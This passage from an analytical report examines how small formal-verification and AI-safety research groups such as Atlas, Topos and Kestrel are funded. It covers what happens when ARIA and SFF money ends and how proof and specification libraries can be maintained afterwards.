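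Contracts can also pay for tool maintenance. Kestrel has written many extensions to ACL2, an established theorem prover with its own community of users, and it can use them on one project after another. Keeping these tools working is part of every job, so no sponsor has to fund maintenance separately. Government agencies often also pay part of a contractor's indirect costs, such as accounting and rent, as Topos's US funders do on some research grants. A donor who pays only for a prototype covers neither maintenance nor indirect costs.

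The drawback is that sponsors with a military or intelligence purpose decide which problems Kestrel works on. Few defence programmes would fund a theory of irreversible mistakes in general AI, or pay Atlas to look for neglected problems. Kestrel's survival may not be typical either, since other institutes may have followed the same method and closed. Kestrel already advertises work close to what several of the newer groups want to do, including AI that writes and repairs proofs, verification of code written by language models, and verified monitors around AI systems.

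### If the largest funder leaves

Atlas received no money from SFF in 2025, and its total income in the year to April 2026 averaged $35,000 a month, 44% of its average monthly spending since 2024. That would support two or three people and very little else. If SFF's donors lost interest once the 2026 grant was spent, Atlas could probably survive as Miyazono and an assistant, but it could not keep a team of strategists.

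The amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives also varies from year to year. Its published totals add up to $42 million for 2023, including Lightspeed's grants, and $24 million for the two rounds of 2024, so a group could receive much less even if SFF's opinion of it stayed the same. Matching pledges don't reliably fill the gap. Topos would have to raise $209,000 elsewhere to collect all of its 2026 pledge at a two-to-one rate, and it would be wrong to count the pledge as runway before then.

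The end of ARIA's programme in late 2027 would directly affect only Topos, the one group of the four with a known contract still running in August 2026. The table above indicates that Topos as a whole could absorb the loss for well over a year, though its British organisation would need help from its parent. ALTER has already lost two of its main funders, ARIA and SFF, which stopped paying at about the same time. What happened to its staff and research after that is not public.

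The indirect effect, more competition for other funding, may be larger. When ARIA's money stops, all its teams will look for new funders. Atlas and the Beneficial AI Foundation have no ARIA contract, but they would be competing with those teams. ARIA's £59m over about 42 months is about £1.4m ($1.9 million) a month. SFF's two 2024 rounds averaged $2 million a month for all its causes, from pandemics to nuclear war, so SFF would have to roughly double its giving to replace ARIA's money.

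### Whether a short life matters

A small nonprofit, like a research project, can arguably end without having failed. Jason Gross left Atlas after a few months and reportedly started a company. Rademaker took CSLib to a larger host, and the hardware project became Earendil. According to Miyazono, Shaowei Lin returned to Atlas part-time after leaving Topos. These people are still at work, and several have more money behind them than before.

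Running a permanent organisation also costs money. Topos classed 35% of its 2025 spending as management and general costs, including $86,580 for accounting and $58,817 for legal work. A fiscal sponsor would have taken over at least part of that work. If every small group built an organisation designed to last for decades, donors would have to fund many audits. AI is also changing the work quickly, and an organisation with a lease and a payroll might find it hard to stop building a tool that general-purpose models have overtaken.

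Specifications and proof libraries that other people build on need upkeep, because they are useful only while they match the software around them. If the developers of curve25519-dalek release a faster version, for instance, maintainers have to repair the proofs. Maintainers who don't know why the specification limits each word to a certain size may loosen a limit to make a proof pass. Lean libraries also need regular repairs to work with new releases of Lean, the proof assistant.

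Money for this kind of work is also scarce well outside AI safety. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) explains why the project, which makes a free program for cleaning up messy data, was unlikely to keep paying for a general-purpose developer. The post needed $140,000 to $160,000 a year, while funders preferred clearly scoped work with milestones. If a well-known tool with many users has trouble funding such a post, a specification library with a few dozen users will probably have more. An endowment would avoid this problem but would cost far more at the start. To pay one developer $150,000 a year, a fund that spends 4% annually would need $3.75 million, which is more than SFF's donors gave Atlas in 2024 and 2026 together.

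AI may make upkeep much cheaper. If a coding agent can repair a broken proof overnight, one person could look after several libraries, and a library might survive a year with nobody in charge. This would help more with proofs than with specifications, because somebody still has to decide whether a change in the code's behaviour is a mistake or intended.

What is lost when funding ends depends on what a group makes. Atlas currently finds problems, writes proposals and recruits founders, and little would decay if it closed once the new organisations were running. Its roadmap and published list of problems would still be readable. By contrast, nobody has publicly taken over the specification tool since its grant ran out. If the prototype was any good, that is a loss, and $300,000 was a high price for experience that stayed with a few people.

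A sudden stop in funding would do the most damage to Topos's modelling software and the Beneficial AI Foundation's proofs, because they become more valuable as more people rely on them. Ammann expects the most consequential uses of ARIA's toolkit to come after the programme ends, from people outside it, which will require somebody to maintain the toolkit. CSLib is the better model because it moved to a larger host and had sponsors for its technical lead about two months after its launch, while companies were still interested.

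Funders could make such moves more common by paying for them in advance. Employing a maintainer for three years at $150,000 a year would cost $450,000, about an eighth of the average award in ARIA's cybersecurity call. A university, a larger nonprofit or a company that uses the software could employ the maintainer instead of the group that built it, provided that one of them agrees to do so before that group's money runs out.
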